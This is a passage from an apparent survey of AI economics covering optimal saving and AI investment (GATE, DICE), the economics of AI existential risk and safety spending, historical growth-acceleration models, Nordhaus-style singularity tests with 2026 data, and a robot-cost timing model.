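High returns raise saving from $2 to $13 if wages continue, but lower it from $41 to $18 if wages disappear, because the household can then live on smaller savings. With η = 1, a household that expected no other income would save $50 whatever the return.

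The kind of asset a household holds can therefore matter as much as how much it saves. Assets that do well when wages disappear provide more money when the household needs it most. Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) considers this insurance as a reason AI progress might raise stock prices.

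## How much to invest in AI itself

A society that has decided how much to save still has to divide its savings between AI and other capital. AI investment covers chips, data centers, and research on software and hardware. The basic rule is to invest in AI until the last dollar brings society the same return as a dollar invested in other capital.

The comparison has to allow for how quickly each asset loses value. Suppose 30% of chips fail each year, the price of computing falls 27% a year, and ordinary capital earns a net 5% a year. Then $100 of chips has to earn about $62 in its first year to be worth buying. If 6.5% of ordinary capital wears out each year, $100 of it has to earn only $11.50.

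### Private and social returns

Companies invest for their own profit, which can be smaller or larger than the benefit to society. Others learn from a company's research without paying for it, so the company captures only part of the benefit. But some of its profit may come from customers it takes from rivals, which is no gain to society. And if its product could cause a disaster, other people bear most of the risk.

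Suppose a $100 million research project earns its owner $12 million a year, $5 million of it at rivals' expense, and other companies gain $10 million a year from its ideas. The private return is 12% and the social return is 17%, so companies will fund too few such projects. If the project also adds a three-in-a-billion chance each year of killing everyone in the United States, that risk costs about $10 million a year at $10 million per life, which cuts the social return to 7%.

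In a review of GATE, a model of AI investment from the research organization Epoch AI, economist Ben Golub points out that companies may overinvest to gain a stronger claim on future monopoly profits. He also doubts that companies necessarily do too little AI research, since they ignore the risks it creates for everyone else.

### How GATE works

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) models a planner who divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. The planner maximizes people's total discounted wellbeing, with η = 1.45 and ρ = 5%.

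What AI can do depends on "effective compute", the number of calculations the world's chips perform, adjusted for software efficiency. At first, a dollar of chips performs about 10^18 calculations a year. Hardware research improves only new chips, while software research makes every existing chip more useful. Ideas get harder to find in both fields, and progress slows as it nears a physical limit. Under the default settings, doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10%.

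The planner then splits effective compute between training new AI systems and running existing ones. Training determines which tasks AI can do. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 calculations. Automation starts to spread at about 10^30.5 calculations, and each further tenfold increase automates roughly another 15% of tasks, until AI can do every task at 10^36.5. Letting a system compute for longer on each task can reduce the training needed by up to a factor of about 300.

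The rest of the computing runs "digital workers". The hardest tasks take 10^24 calculations a year per worker, which requires $1 million of chips at the initial prices. That is far more cautious than Erdil and Besiroglu's earlier estimate of $15,000, but the cost falls as technology improves. By default, hardware can become up to 100,000 times as efficient and software up to 10,000 times.

Digital and human workers then produce output together with ordinary capital. Tasks are gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.6. Higher output pays for more AI investment, which automates more tasks. Technology outside AI does not improve.

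### GATE's optimal path

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that optimal AI investment for 2025 in Epoch AI's *GATE* model was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. According to the model's 2025 announcement, investment in computing alone could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. Most of this spending comes before AI produces much of value.

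Potlogea and Ho explain the figure by how much automation could be worth, since the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. If investment brought full automation forward by one year, from eleven years away to ten, the world would gain an extra $50 trillion in ten years, which is worth $31 trillion today at a discount rate of 5%. But if consumption grew 10% a year, the Keynes–Ramsey rule with GATE's values of ρ and η would imply a discount rate of 19.5%, and the gain would be worth only about $8 trillion. The case for spending $25 trillion therefore depends on automation multiplying output, not just replacing today's wages.

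In GATE, growth exceeds 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and reaches 30% when AI can do between 50% and 70%. Such rates require very fast automation. With σ at 0.6, raising the automated share from 10% to 30% can increase output by at most about 90%, if other capital grows in proportion. At 20% growth, output would rise by that much in three and a half years. Automation is this fast in GATE because investment is so high, and growth would not reach these rates without it.

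### Adjustment costs, uncertainty and harder automation

GATE makes it expensive to expand computing quickly, because chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialized suppliers. Let x be the chips added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. The average cost of a chip, as a multiple of its ordinary price, is

[(1 + ax)^χ − 1]/(χax),

where a is two years and χ sets how steeply costs rise. The default for χ is 4, and the model allows values from 3 to 5.

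| Chips added in a year, relative to the stock | Cost multiple, χ = 3 | χ = 4 | χ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 100% | 4.3 | 10 | 24 |
| 200% | 10 | 39 | 156 |

At the default, a planner who is already adding 200% a year gets only 24% more chips by doubling the budget. Steeper costs are a reason to spread the investment over more years, and they mean that much of GATE's enormous investment pays for higher prices instead of more computing.

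Potlogea and Ho tested two other obstacles. In one, they had the planner underestimate the effect of research spending by a factor of ten, to imitate companies that capture only a small part of the benefit. This barely changed initial investment. In the other, the planner believed there was a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together, the two obstacles reduced initial investment from 24% of output to about 15%. When they also assumed that displaced workers never move to other tasks, growth was 12% a year at 40% automation, but still became explosive around full automation.

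Uncertainty could have a larger effect in reality, because a real company can wait and learn from its competitors' spending, while GATE's planner learns how far automation can go only by training larger systems.

The computing needed for full automation is also highly uncertain. GATE allows values from 10^33 to 10^41 calculations, and the upper end is about 30,000 times the default. If automation takes that much computing, the same investment automates fewer tasks and takes longer to pay off.

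GATE's numbers are not meant as forecasts. Potlogea and Ho consider the default result of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI calls the quantitative results unreliable and warns that some may be optimization errors. GATE leaves out shortages of data, competition between AI companies, and the robots that physical work would require. It also leaves out progress in other technologies, which would make growth faster. Golub's main concern is that GATE keeps σ fixed, although the way people and AI complement each other may change greatly as AI improves.

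Potlogea and Ho accept that they may have missed flaws in the model that investors see. They still take the results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, before counting the harm AI might do.

### Why optimal investment can fall and then rise

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, reach much lower figures in one of their two scenarios. They add an AI sector to DICE, a model of the economy and the climate. In the modest scenario, AI resembles earlier information technology, and income per person grows 2.1% a year in 2100, compared with 1.8% without the AI sector. In the transformative scenario, which they base on past industrial revolutions, income per person grows 4.1%.

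Leaving aside climate damage, the optimal AI investment rate in the modest scenario falls to about 2.1% of output in 2050, then rises to 3.7% in 2100. Two effects of AI produce this pattern.

AI speeds up research, which favors investing early. In the model, AI adds to technology growth in proportion to

AI output × A^(−β),

where A^(−β) is the usual drag from ideas getting harder to find. If this were AI's only effect, the optimal rate would decline over time.

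AI also automates tasks, which raises the exponent on capital in production, and the benefit comes later. One reason is that a higher exponent is more valuable when there is more capital. In a Cobb–Douglas economy, each tenfold increase in capital per worker increases the gain from raising the exponent by 0.01 by about 2.3% of output. If automation were AI's only effect, the optimal rate would generally rise.

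Climate damage reduces the return on AI capital. With weak climate policy, the optimal AI investment rate in 2100 is 3.3% in the modest scenario and 5.1% in the transformative one. Limiting warming to 2°C raises these rates to 3.7% and 12.7%, because it protects the output that AI will later help produce. This holds even though AI adds to emissions.

Optimal AI investment is also huge at the start of the transformative scenario. Ye and colleagues give the spending on cutting emissions and its ratio to AI investment. Allowing for rounding, these figures imply optimal AI investment of between $14 trillion and $30 trillion in 2025. The model is very different from GATE and never produces explosive growth, but its optimal AI investment is similar to GATE's if AI is transformative.

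### Actual investment

*GATE* puts 2024 investment in computing at about $200 billion, and spending has since risen quickly. The Goldman Sachs estimate mentioned earlier, $7.6 trillion over five years, averages about $1.5 trillion a year. If spending keeps rising, spending in 2026 will be below that average.

| | AI investment, share of world output |
|---|---|
| Computing investment in 2024 (*GATE*) | 0.2% |
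| Goldman Sachs's five-year average | A little over 1% |
| Modest scenario in 2050, no climate damage (Ye and colleagues) | 2.1% |
| 2025 optimum with uncertainty and undervalued research (Potlogea and Ho) | 15% |
| 2025 optimum, default settings (Potlogea and Ho) | 24% |

Even the more cautious GATE result is more than ten times the Goldman Sachs average. The categories differ somewhat, since the optimal figures include research and the first two may leave some of it out, but that cannot explain so large a gap.

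Actual spending is much closer to what would be optimal if AI were just another information technology. Most investors may expect it to be. Or they may expect more from AI but doubt that they will keep the profits, or worry about future taxes and regulation. Low investment alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Neither model includes the possibility that AI causes a catastrophe. Charles Jones studied this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He asked how large a one-time risk of killing everyone people should accept if AI would raise growth to 10% a year.

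The answer depends mostly on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. In slides summarizing the results, Jones (2025) reports that people with η = 1 should accept a risk of up to 33%. If η is 2 or 3, the limit falls to 2% or less.

This is because a high η limits how much consumption can improve life. Suppose a year of life today is worth 4.5 times a year's consumption, which is roughly what valuing 40 remaining years at $10 million implies. With η = 2, we can write the wellbeing from a year of life as 5.5 − 1/c, where consumption c equals 1 today. Even unlimited consumption raises this only from 4.5 to 5.5, so it would not be worth more than an 18% risk of death. The limit falls to 10% with η = 3, while there is no limit with η = 1. Jones's cutoffs for η of 2 and 3 are much lower than these because growth takes time and people would get richer even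 without AI.

A high η therefore argues against rapid AI investment twice over, since it also lowers the best saving rate.

The answer changes again if AI also helps people live longer. Jones finds that even people with η = 3 should accept a risk of about 25% if faster growth would halve the death rate. A simple calculation gives the same figure. If people face a 1% chance of death each year and discount the future by another 1%, their expected discounted lifespan is 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises it to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 25% chance of losing all those years brings the expected value back to 50.

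This argument treats extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths. Someone who also values future generations would accept far less risk, because a cure for cancer would not make up for losing those generations. The argument also assumes that people must take the gamble now or never. If a ten-year delay could make AI much safer, the relevant comparison would be between AI now and safer AI later.

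But delay has its own risks. Jones cites Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who argue that humanity may be in a period when it is advanced enough to face serious danger but not yet rich enough to spend adequately on safety. If so, faster growth could reduce the total risk by shortening that period.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

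By a rough calculation, the amount worth spending could be large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is 5–6% of GDP a year. This is an upper limit because it assumes the money would remove the whole risk.

Jones's full model has a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, and spending can remove up to half of this risk. Spending equal to one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. In the March 2025 draft, with η = 2 and no value placed on future generations, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If the risk is 0.5%, optimal spending falls to 8.3%.

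These two figures appear too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. Under Jones's assumptions, it would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The likely cause is that the calculation values a life at 180 of the model's ten-year periods of consumption, when it should use 180 years.

Correcting this leaves the method intact but requires a risk ten times as large for the same spending.

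| Risk of extinction without spending | Best spending in the draft, share of GDP | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 5% | – | 8.3% |
| 10% | – | 15.8% |

With the correction, spending anything is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The case for spending a lot could still be strong. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Those estimates do not necessarily refer to the next ten years, however. Valuing future generations would lower the threshold.

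In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. Under his central assumptions, the corrected calculation supports spending that much only if the risk is above about 2.6%.

The effectiveness of the spending matters as much as the size of the risk, and there is little evidence about it. If spending one year's GDP could eliminate 90% of the removable risk instead of half, the risk needed to justify any spending would fall from 2.4% to about 0.7%. Jones's formula also assumes that the first 1% of a year's GDP removes less than 1% of the removable risk. If some cheap precautions would remove much more than that, they could be worth paying for even when the risk is small.

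The right amount to spend on safety would also rise as people got richer. In the earlier example with η = 2, a year of life is worth 4.5 times annual consumption today. For someone who consumes ten times as much, it is worth 54 times their own annual consumption, because another dollar adds so little to their wellbeing. A society that AI had already made rich should therefore spend a much larger share of its income on safety than a poorer society facing the same risk.

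## What past growth and current data show

How much to save, or to invest in AI, depends on how likely explosive growth is, and history supports two opposite forecasts. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years, which suggests that it will keep growing at about that rate. But the growth of world output has sped up over the last ten thousand years. By the figures Davidson uses, it first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the pattern continued, a third would raise growth to 30% a year within a few decades.

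### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) explains the acceleration with two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that whenever better technology lifts income above subsistence, population grows until income falls back. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so a larger population finds ideas faster.

Let L be the population and W a fixed amount of land, so that output is

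Y = A L^α W^(1−α).

If income per person always returns to the same level, A must be proportional to L^(1−α). Population therefore grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Since technology's growth rate is proportional to population, population's growth rate is also proportional to population, which is hyperbolic growth with ε = 1.

If the rule held exactly, dividing the growth rate by the population would always give the same number. The last column of the next table shows this ratio for Kremer's data.

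| Year | Population (millions) | Annual growth until the next estimate | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.03% | 6.7% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.7% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.6% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.5% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 0.7% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 0.4% |

The rule works well for these dates between 1000 and 1960. Over the whole record, growth rose with population but less than proportionally. After the 1960s, growth fell while population kept rising.

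Kremer also compares societies that had no contact with one another. Those that started with more people later grew faster in both technology and population, as the model implies. Only a handful of such societies existed, but this evidence does not depend on the shape of the worldwide curve.

The acceleration is also compatible with ideas getting harder to find. If technology follows the earlier research equation, g_A ∝ A^(−β) L^λ, the growth rate of population is proportional to

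L^(λ − β × land's share of income).

With λ = 1 and β = 3, as in the modern American economy, growth accelerates if land's share is below one-third. Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate and uses 10% in an example that includes capital. At 10%, growth is proportional to L^0.7. Strongly diminishing returns to research did not prevent acceleration as long as more output meant more people. Trammell and Korinek point out that the same equations describe a fully automated economy, with machines in place of people.

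### A date for infinite output

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on November 13, 2026. That date has passed, and for decades population growth has been well below its 1968 peak of 2.1% a year.

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) applies the same idea to world output, with much more careful statistics. In its model, growth depends on output raised to the power ε, and random shocks affect everything afterward, as a plague might delay an invention by centuries. Data from 10,000 BC to 2019 give an ε of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Any value above zero leads to a singularity, where output becomes infinite, if nothing interrupts growth. The median date for this is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side, and the model's probability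 that it never happens is about 1 in 10^69.

Roodman does not believe output will become infinite. A companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), acknowledges that the range of dates allows for random events and imprecise estimates, but not for the equation being wrong.

There is good reason to think the model is wrong. For each date, Roodman fitted it to the data from before that date and simulated what should have come next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations. If the model were right, only about 1% of series with 14 dates, like this one, would contain three such results in a row. Since 1990, growth has instead been slower than the model predicts.

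The 2047 date depends on treating this recent shortfall as temporary. Without the random shocks, output on a hyperbola with ε = 0.55 and a singularity in 2047 grows at 6.5% a year in 2019 (1/(0.55 × 28)) and 8.7% in 2026. But world output grew only about 3.7% a year over the 19 years before 2019, doubling in that time. Starting from that rate in 2019, the same ε gives a singularity around 2069. Growth of 3% a year from 2019 would have raised output by 23% by 2026, compared with 69% on the path to 2047.

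### Gradual acceleration or separate eras

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the same history as a few eras of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. His preferred version has three eras.

| Era | Time for output to double | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
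| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each doubling time is roughly 140 to 250 times shorter than the previous one. Another reduction of that size would make output double every one to two weeks. That is faster than the most speculative solar power design described earlier, which would take about 16 days to double.

Three eras are too few to support such a forecast. If the industrial era had lasted for as many doublings as one of the earlier two, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996. A four-term version of the model puts the start of the next era between 1963 and 2162, with a doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. The industrial era's own doubling time of 6.3 years is also a projection, because Hanson estimates that the change from farming is still under way. A 6.3-year doubling time implies growth of almost 12% a year, and actual growth has not come close to that.

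Hanson's curves miss the data by less than 2% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. But they have eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbola has only two or three, so they should fit more closely.

The disagreement matters for forecasting because past growth gives some indication of when the next acceleration will come if growth accelerates smoothly with output, but little if growth jumps when a new way of producing things appears. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an online debate about a critique by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, Garfinkel thinks growth within each era was probably irregular, with a rough upper limit. Roodman accepts that growth may have come in episodes, but replies that the important question is whether ε is above zero, not whether it equals 1. He adds that a series of ever-faster eras would also end in a singularity.

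The early data are too poor to settle this. Roodman's first figure for world output, $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, is an estimate of 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. If the population was really 2 million, it grew four times as fast over the next 5,000 years as Kremer's table implies. The studies are also not independent checks on one another, since Kremer and Hanson take most of their population figures for the years before the 20th century from the same book, by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones.

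Growth has accelerated overall, even if the data contain large errors. The population grew from 4 million to 720 million in 1750 at an average of only 0.04% a year, and modern growth is many times faster. It is unclear whether growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution, or whether that one enormous change makes the whole record look like a trend.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

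Davidson offers one explanation for both the long acceleration and the steady growth since. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Around 1880, people in the leading economies began to have fewer children as they became richer. Output could still fund more machines and research, but it no longer produced more researchers, and growth stopped accelerating soon afterward. If AI systems could do research, output could once again expand the supply of researchers, and Davidson expects that, by default, growth would accelerate again.

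This is a better argument than extending a curve because it gives a reason for the curve to bend when it did, though the timing is only approximate. In Kremer's data, world population growth rose from about 0.8% a year in the late 19th century to 2% in the 1960s, so the link between output and population ended much later for the world than for the leading economies.

The more important limitation is that the argument assumes AI will be a good enough researcher and that machines will be able to do the other work. Evidence from past growth suggests what happens when the supply of researchers grows with output, but it cannot show that either assumption is true.

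Roodman argues that steady growth is the greater puzzle. In standard models, growth accelerates or dies away if output can expand every input, and it stays constant only if something outside the model holds it constant. The steady growth of the last century or two could therefore be a pause in the acceleration. But American income per person rose about 17-fold between 1870 and 2014. If its growth rate had risen with income at an ε of 0.55, growth would have become nearly five times as fast. Instead it stayed at about 2%, which is strong evidence that growth no longer speeds up with income in this way, unless something restores the feedback from output to inputs.

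Davidson gives more weight to steady growth for the near future and to the long record for later decades, and concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. Stagnation is also plausible because population growth is slowing. Roodman's model becomes even less stable when it includes natural resources that growth can use up, with output exploding and then collapsing.

The economists in a survey that Davidson cites were much more confident in steady growth. On average, they expected world income per person to grow 2.1% a year until 2100, and all were at least 90% sure that growth would average less than 5%. But they were shown only 20th-century data, were not asked about AI, and rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

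### Nordhaus's tests

If machines are starting to replace people throughout the economy, some signs should appear in ordinary economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017, final version 2021), Nordhaus looks for these signs in American data, using "singularity" to mean growth above 20% a year.

The tests come from a model in which computers and software improve quickly and σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is above 1. Capital then earns a rising share of income, and growth accelerates.

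| What should happen | What the data showed, up to about 2015 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ is above 1 | About 1, with no clear difference in either direction | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
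| Computers, software and other information capital become a larger part of all capital | A rising share overall, but a falling one recently for computers | Positive |
| Productivity rises in industries that use computers, even if statistics miss the improvement in computers themselves | No broad acceleration | Negative |

The second and last rows refer to total factor productivity, not output per hour. Nordhaus also used data on 89 categories since 1929 to test whether consumers shift their spending toward goods that become cheaper quickly. Consumers shifted slightly away from those goods, as Baumol's cost disease predicts, but this lowered growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

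To judge how far off a singularity might be, Nordhaus simulated an economy with σ at 1.25 and capital that becomes 10% more productive each year. Growth passed 20% when capital's share reached about 80%. At the recent rate of increase, capital's share in the United States would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years.

Extrapolating capital's share in a straight line is unreliable because the model does not imply a linear path. Raising the share from 40% to 80% takes about 7,800 times as much effective capital per worker if σ is 1.25, but only 36 times as much if σ is 2. If AI raised σ, the share could rise far faster than it has in the past.

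Estimates of σ are therefore less informative about the future than they seem. Most are at or below 1. The figures from Jones and Tonetti discussed earlier range from 0.3 to 0.7, and Trammell and Korinek rely on a 2022 review of the evidence by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues. Trammell and Korinek reject Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman's claim that σ is already above 1, partly because growth should then be accelerating. But these estimates describe how firms respond to wages with the machines that exist now. A robot that could do any job would change σ, and the earlier data would not have revealed that change.

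Trammell and Korinek argue that if machines able to do all work can be built at any fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building, even without a breakthrough. If wages grow 2% a year, a robot that is ten times too expensive today would become profitable after about 116 years. Better technology would make it profitable sooner.

The test based on the ratio of capital to output has a different problem, because the ratio can fall whether or not there is an explosion. In the earlier example of perfect substitutes with fixed technology, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.97 over 20 years. When machines also improve by 5% a year, the ratio first rises to about 0.65 and then falls to 0.38, even though growth is much faster.

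### Updates to 2025 and 2026

Trammell and Korinek report that extending Nordhaus's analysis to 2025 does not change its conclusions. The update, which one of them was still working on, also covers the supply chains for robots and computers, and shows little sign that machines were close to producing more machines on their own.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and adds other measures. Its July 2026 edition rates two of the 12 indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and concludes that there is "no decisive evidence of transformation at present." The team includes Trammell, so this is not an entirely independent check.

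| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; electricity generation; information equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research capital |
| Neutral | Growth of output, labor productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along whole supply chains |

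An indicator counts as at least mild evidence if it is above the 80th percentile of what its earlier behavior would produce. If nothing had changed and the 12 indicators were independent, two or three would pass this threshold by chance. Six did, which suggests that something has changed, though several of the six measure related things.

The two strong ratings are less impressive than they sound. The method compares each indicator with its 2010 trend level, and both of these indicators have been rising for decades, so they can score highly just by continuing to rise.

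The supply-chain measures are the most direct test of self-replicating machines. One of them is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to the owners of capital instead of workers, across the whole supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that machines could make electronics without any human work. The actual share has been flat or falling slightly.

### The American economy in late 2026

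The U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the government's revised estimate (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). This is fast for a rich country, but output rose by about 1.1% over the three months, and a single quarter can easily be unusual. Axios attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by AI. The figure is good evidence of an investment boom but weak evidence of automation, because building a data center adds to output during construction whether or not the AI inside it later makes anyone more productive.

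Productivity is a better test, because machines that replace workers should raise output per hour. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that productivity rose 2.1% over the year, the low end of the range for the past two years. This is close to the long-run growth rate of income per person, which is evidence against explosive growth already being under way in the economy as a whole. It doesn't show how much today's AI will eventually add to productivity, because firms may take years to reorganize around a new technology.

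Labor's share of gross domestic income, counting employee pay and benefits, was 49.6% in the third quarter, according to International Business Times's *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which the share is below half.

Labor's share of income depends on how it is defined. This measure leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work, and it divides employees' pay by gross income, which is income before subtracting depreciation. Suppose gross income is 100, depreciation is 17 and employees receive 50. They get 50% of gross income but 60% of net income. If companies buy more chips that wear out quickly, and depreciation rises to 19 while net income stays at 83, labor's share of gross income falls to 49%, even though employees still receive 50.

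The decline is still evidence, since the models predict a falling labor share. But it began well before modern AI, and Nordhaus found no good explanation for it. It is also slow compared with the earlier example of perfect substitutes, in which the labor share fell by 7 percentage points in the first year. If the share now fell by half a point a year, it would take about 60 years to reach 20%, the level that corresponds to rapid growth in Nordhaus's simulation.

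### How much warning would there be?

Trammell and Korinek argue that steady growth statistics cannot rule out an imminent, research-led explosion in growth, because such an explosion would give "minimal advance warning in conventional economic indicators." This is largely right about the research itself, because national accounts mostly value the software and research that companies produce for their own use at the cost of producing them. If AI made research a thousand times as productive on the same budget, that part of measured output would not change. The effects would appear only once the discoveries improved other products.

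It is less clear that explosive output growth would arrive without warning. A commenter in the debate over Garfinkel's critique imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two and adds little to total growth until it is large. The next table shows how long the warning would last if the rest of the economy grew 2% a year. The warning period starts when total growth reaches 5%, which would be hard to overlook, and ends when it reaches 30%.

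| Time for the automated part to double | Share of the economy when growth reaches 5% | Warning before growth reaches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8% | 10 years |
| 17 months | 5% | 6 years |
| 1 year | 3% | 4 years |
| 7 months | 1% | 2 years |
| 3 months | 0.2% | 10 months |

The doubling times of 7 months with fossil fuels and 17 months with solar power are the earlier estimates of how fast industry could copy itself using current technology. They assume that people reinvest everything, so two to six years is closer to a minimum for growth that depends on building factories. Much shorter warnings require technology that does not exist yet. A research explosion might supply it, but people or machines would still have to build the first factories that use it.

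AI that does office work on existing computers could spread faster. By the earlier calculation, making cognitive work free could raise output by about 78% if displaced workers moved to other tasks. If that happened over two years, output would grow about 33% a year. But the gain would be much smaller unless millions of people changed jobs in that time.

Data that show no clear signs of a growth explosion should lower the probability of some paths more than others. Suppose someone initially gives a 10% chance to an explosion within five years that begins in production, 10% to one that begins in research, and 80% to neither. Suppose also that clear signs would already have appeared with 80% probability in the first case and 10% in each of the other two. If there are no clear signs, the chance of the production-led explosion falls to about 2%, while that of the research-led one rises slightly,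 to about 11%.

The early signs of a research-led growth explosion would appear in AI research itself. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2024 study by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who found that capital's share in AI research was growing substantially and at an accelerating rate. This could mean that machines were becoming more important to research, or just that researchers needed more computing power for their experiments.

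## What the models say about timing

A condition for faster growth is not enough to predict when it will start. If λ/β for software research is above 1, progress accelerates once AI does all of that research, but the ratio does not determine when AI will be able to. The formula T = 1/(ε g₀) and Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' six-year path to a singularity have the same limitation, because both measure time from the start of the feedback.

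To produce a date, a model also needs a threshold, an estimate of how far away it is, and a speed of approach. If the gap closes at a steady percentage rate, then

years to wait = ln(threshold / current level) / rate at which the gap closes.

The threshold can be a price, a level of difficulty or a share of all work, and each choice leads to a different kind of forecast.

### When robots become cheaper than workers

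Trammell and Korinek use a price. They adapt an idea from Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, and suppose that people already know how to build a robot that can do any job, but that it costs too much. Output is

Y = A E^α (L + N)^(1−α),

where E is equipment, L is the number of workers, and N is the number of robots, each of which does one person's work. A robot costs 1/θ, so a dollar buys θ robots.

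While there are no robots, all capital K is equipment. Another dollar of equipment adds αY/K to annual output, and a dollar spent on robots would add θ(1−α)Y/L. People start building robots when the second amount exceeds the first, which happens when

K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1−α).

With α at one-third, capital per worker has to exceed half the cost of a robot. Suppose capital per worker is $300,000 and a robot costs $10 million. Capital per worker must then rise to $5 million, about 17 times its present level. If capital earns 10% a year before depreciation, each worker's equipment earns $30,000 and the worker earns $60,000. The robot would have to earn $1 million, so wages must also rise about 17-fold.

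If capital per worker grows 2% a year, closing a 17-fold gap takes about 140 years, which is the natural logarithm of 17 (about 2.8) divided by 0.02. If the cost of a robot also falls 10% a year, the gap closes at 12% a year and the wait is about 23 years.

| Cost of a robot today | Years to wait if the cost never falls | If it falls 5% a year | 10% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 26 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
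| $10 million | 141 | 40 | 23 | 9 |
| $100 million | 256 | 73 | 43 | 16 |

Faster technical progress makes the forecast date less sensitive to errors in today's cost. A tenfold error changes the date by 115 years if the cost never falls, but by 19 years if it falls 10% a year.

Saving also affects when the economy reaches the threshold, because more capital per worker raises wages and lowers the return that a robot has to match. Doubling the gross saving rate would eventually raise capital per worker about 2.8-fold, as in the Solow model. The economy could then reach the threshold up to 52 years sooner if robot costs stay constant, or up to 9 years sooner if they fall 10% a year.

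However, growth would rise gradually after the economy crossed the threshold. Suppose people save 23% of gross output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and robot costs keep falling 10% a year. In the $10 million example, growth is still 2% when people build the first robots. It reaches 5% about 7 years later, 10% after 15 years, and 30% after nearly 30 years. Explosive growth would therefore begin about half a century from now, since the threshold is 23 years away. If robot costs never fell, it would begin about two centuries after the threshold.

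Falling prices also give people a reason to wait, and Hanson's calculation includes this. If next year's robots will be 10% cheaper, this year's robots lose 10% of their value. A $10 million robot then has to earn about $2 million in its first year instead of $1 million, which adds about six years to the 23 years.

Hanson compares steady growth before and after machines replace workers and leaves out the transition. In the main example, computer prices halve every two years, and growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45%. If some jobs always need people and earn a fifth of what labor used to earn, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

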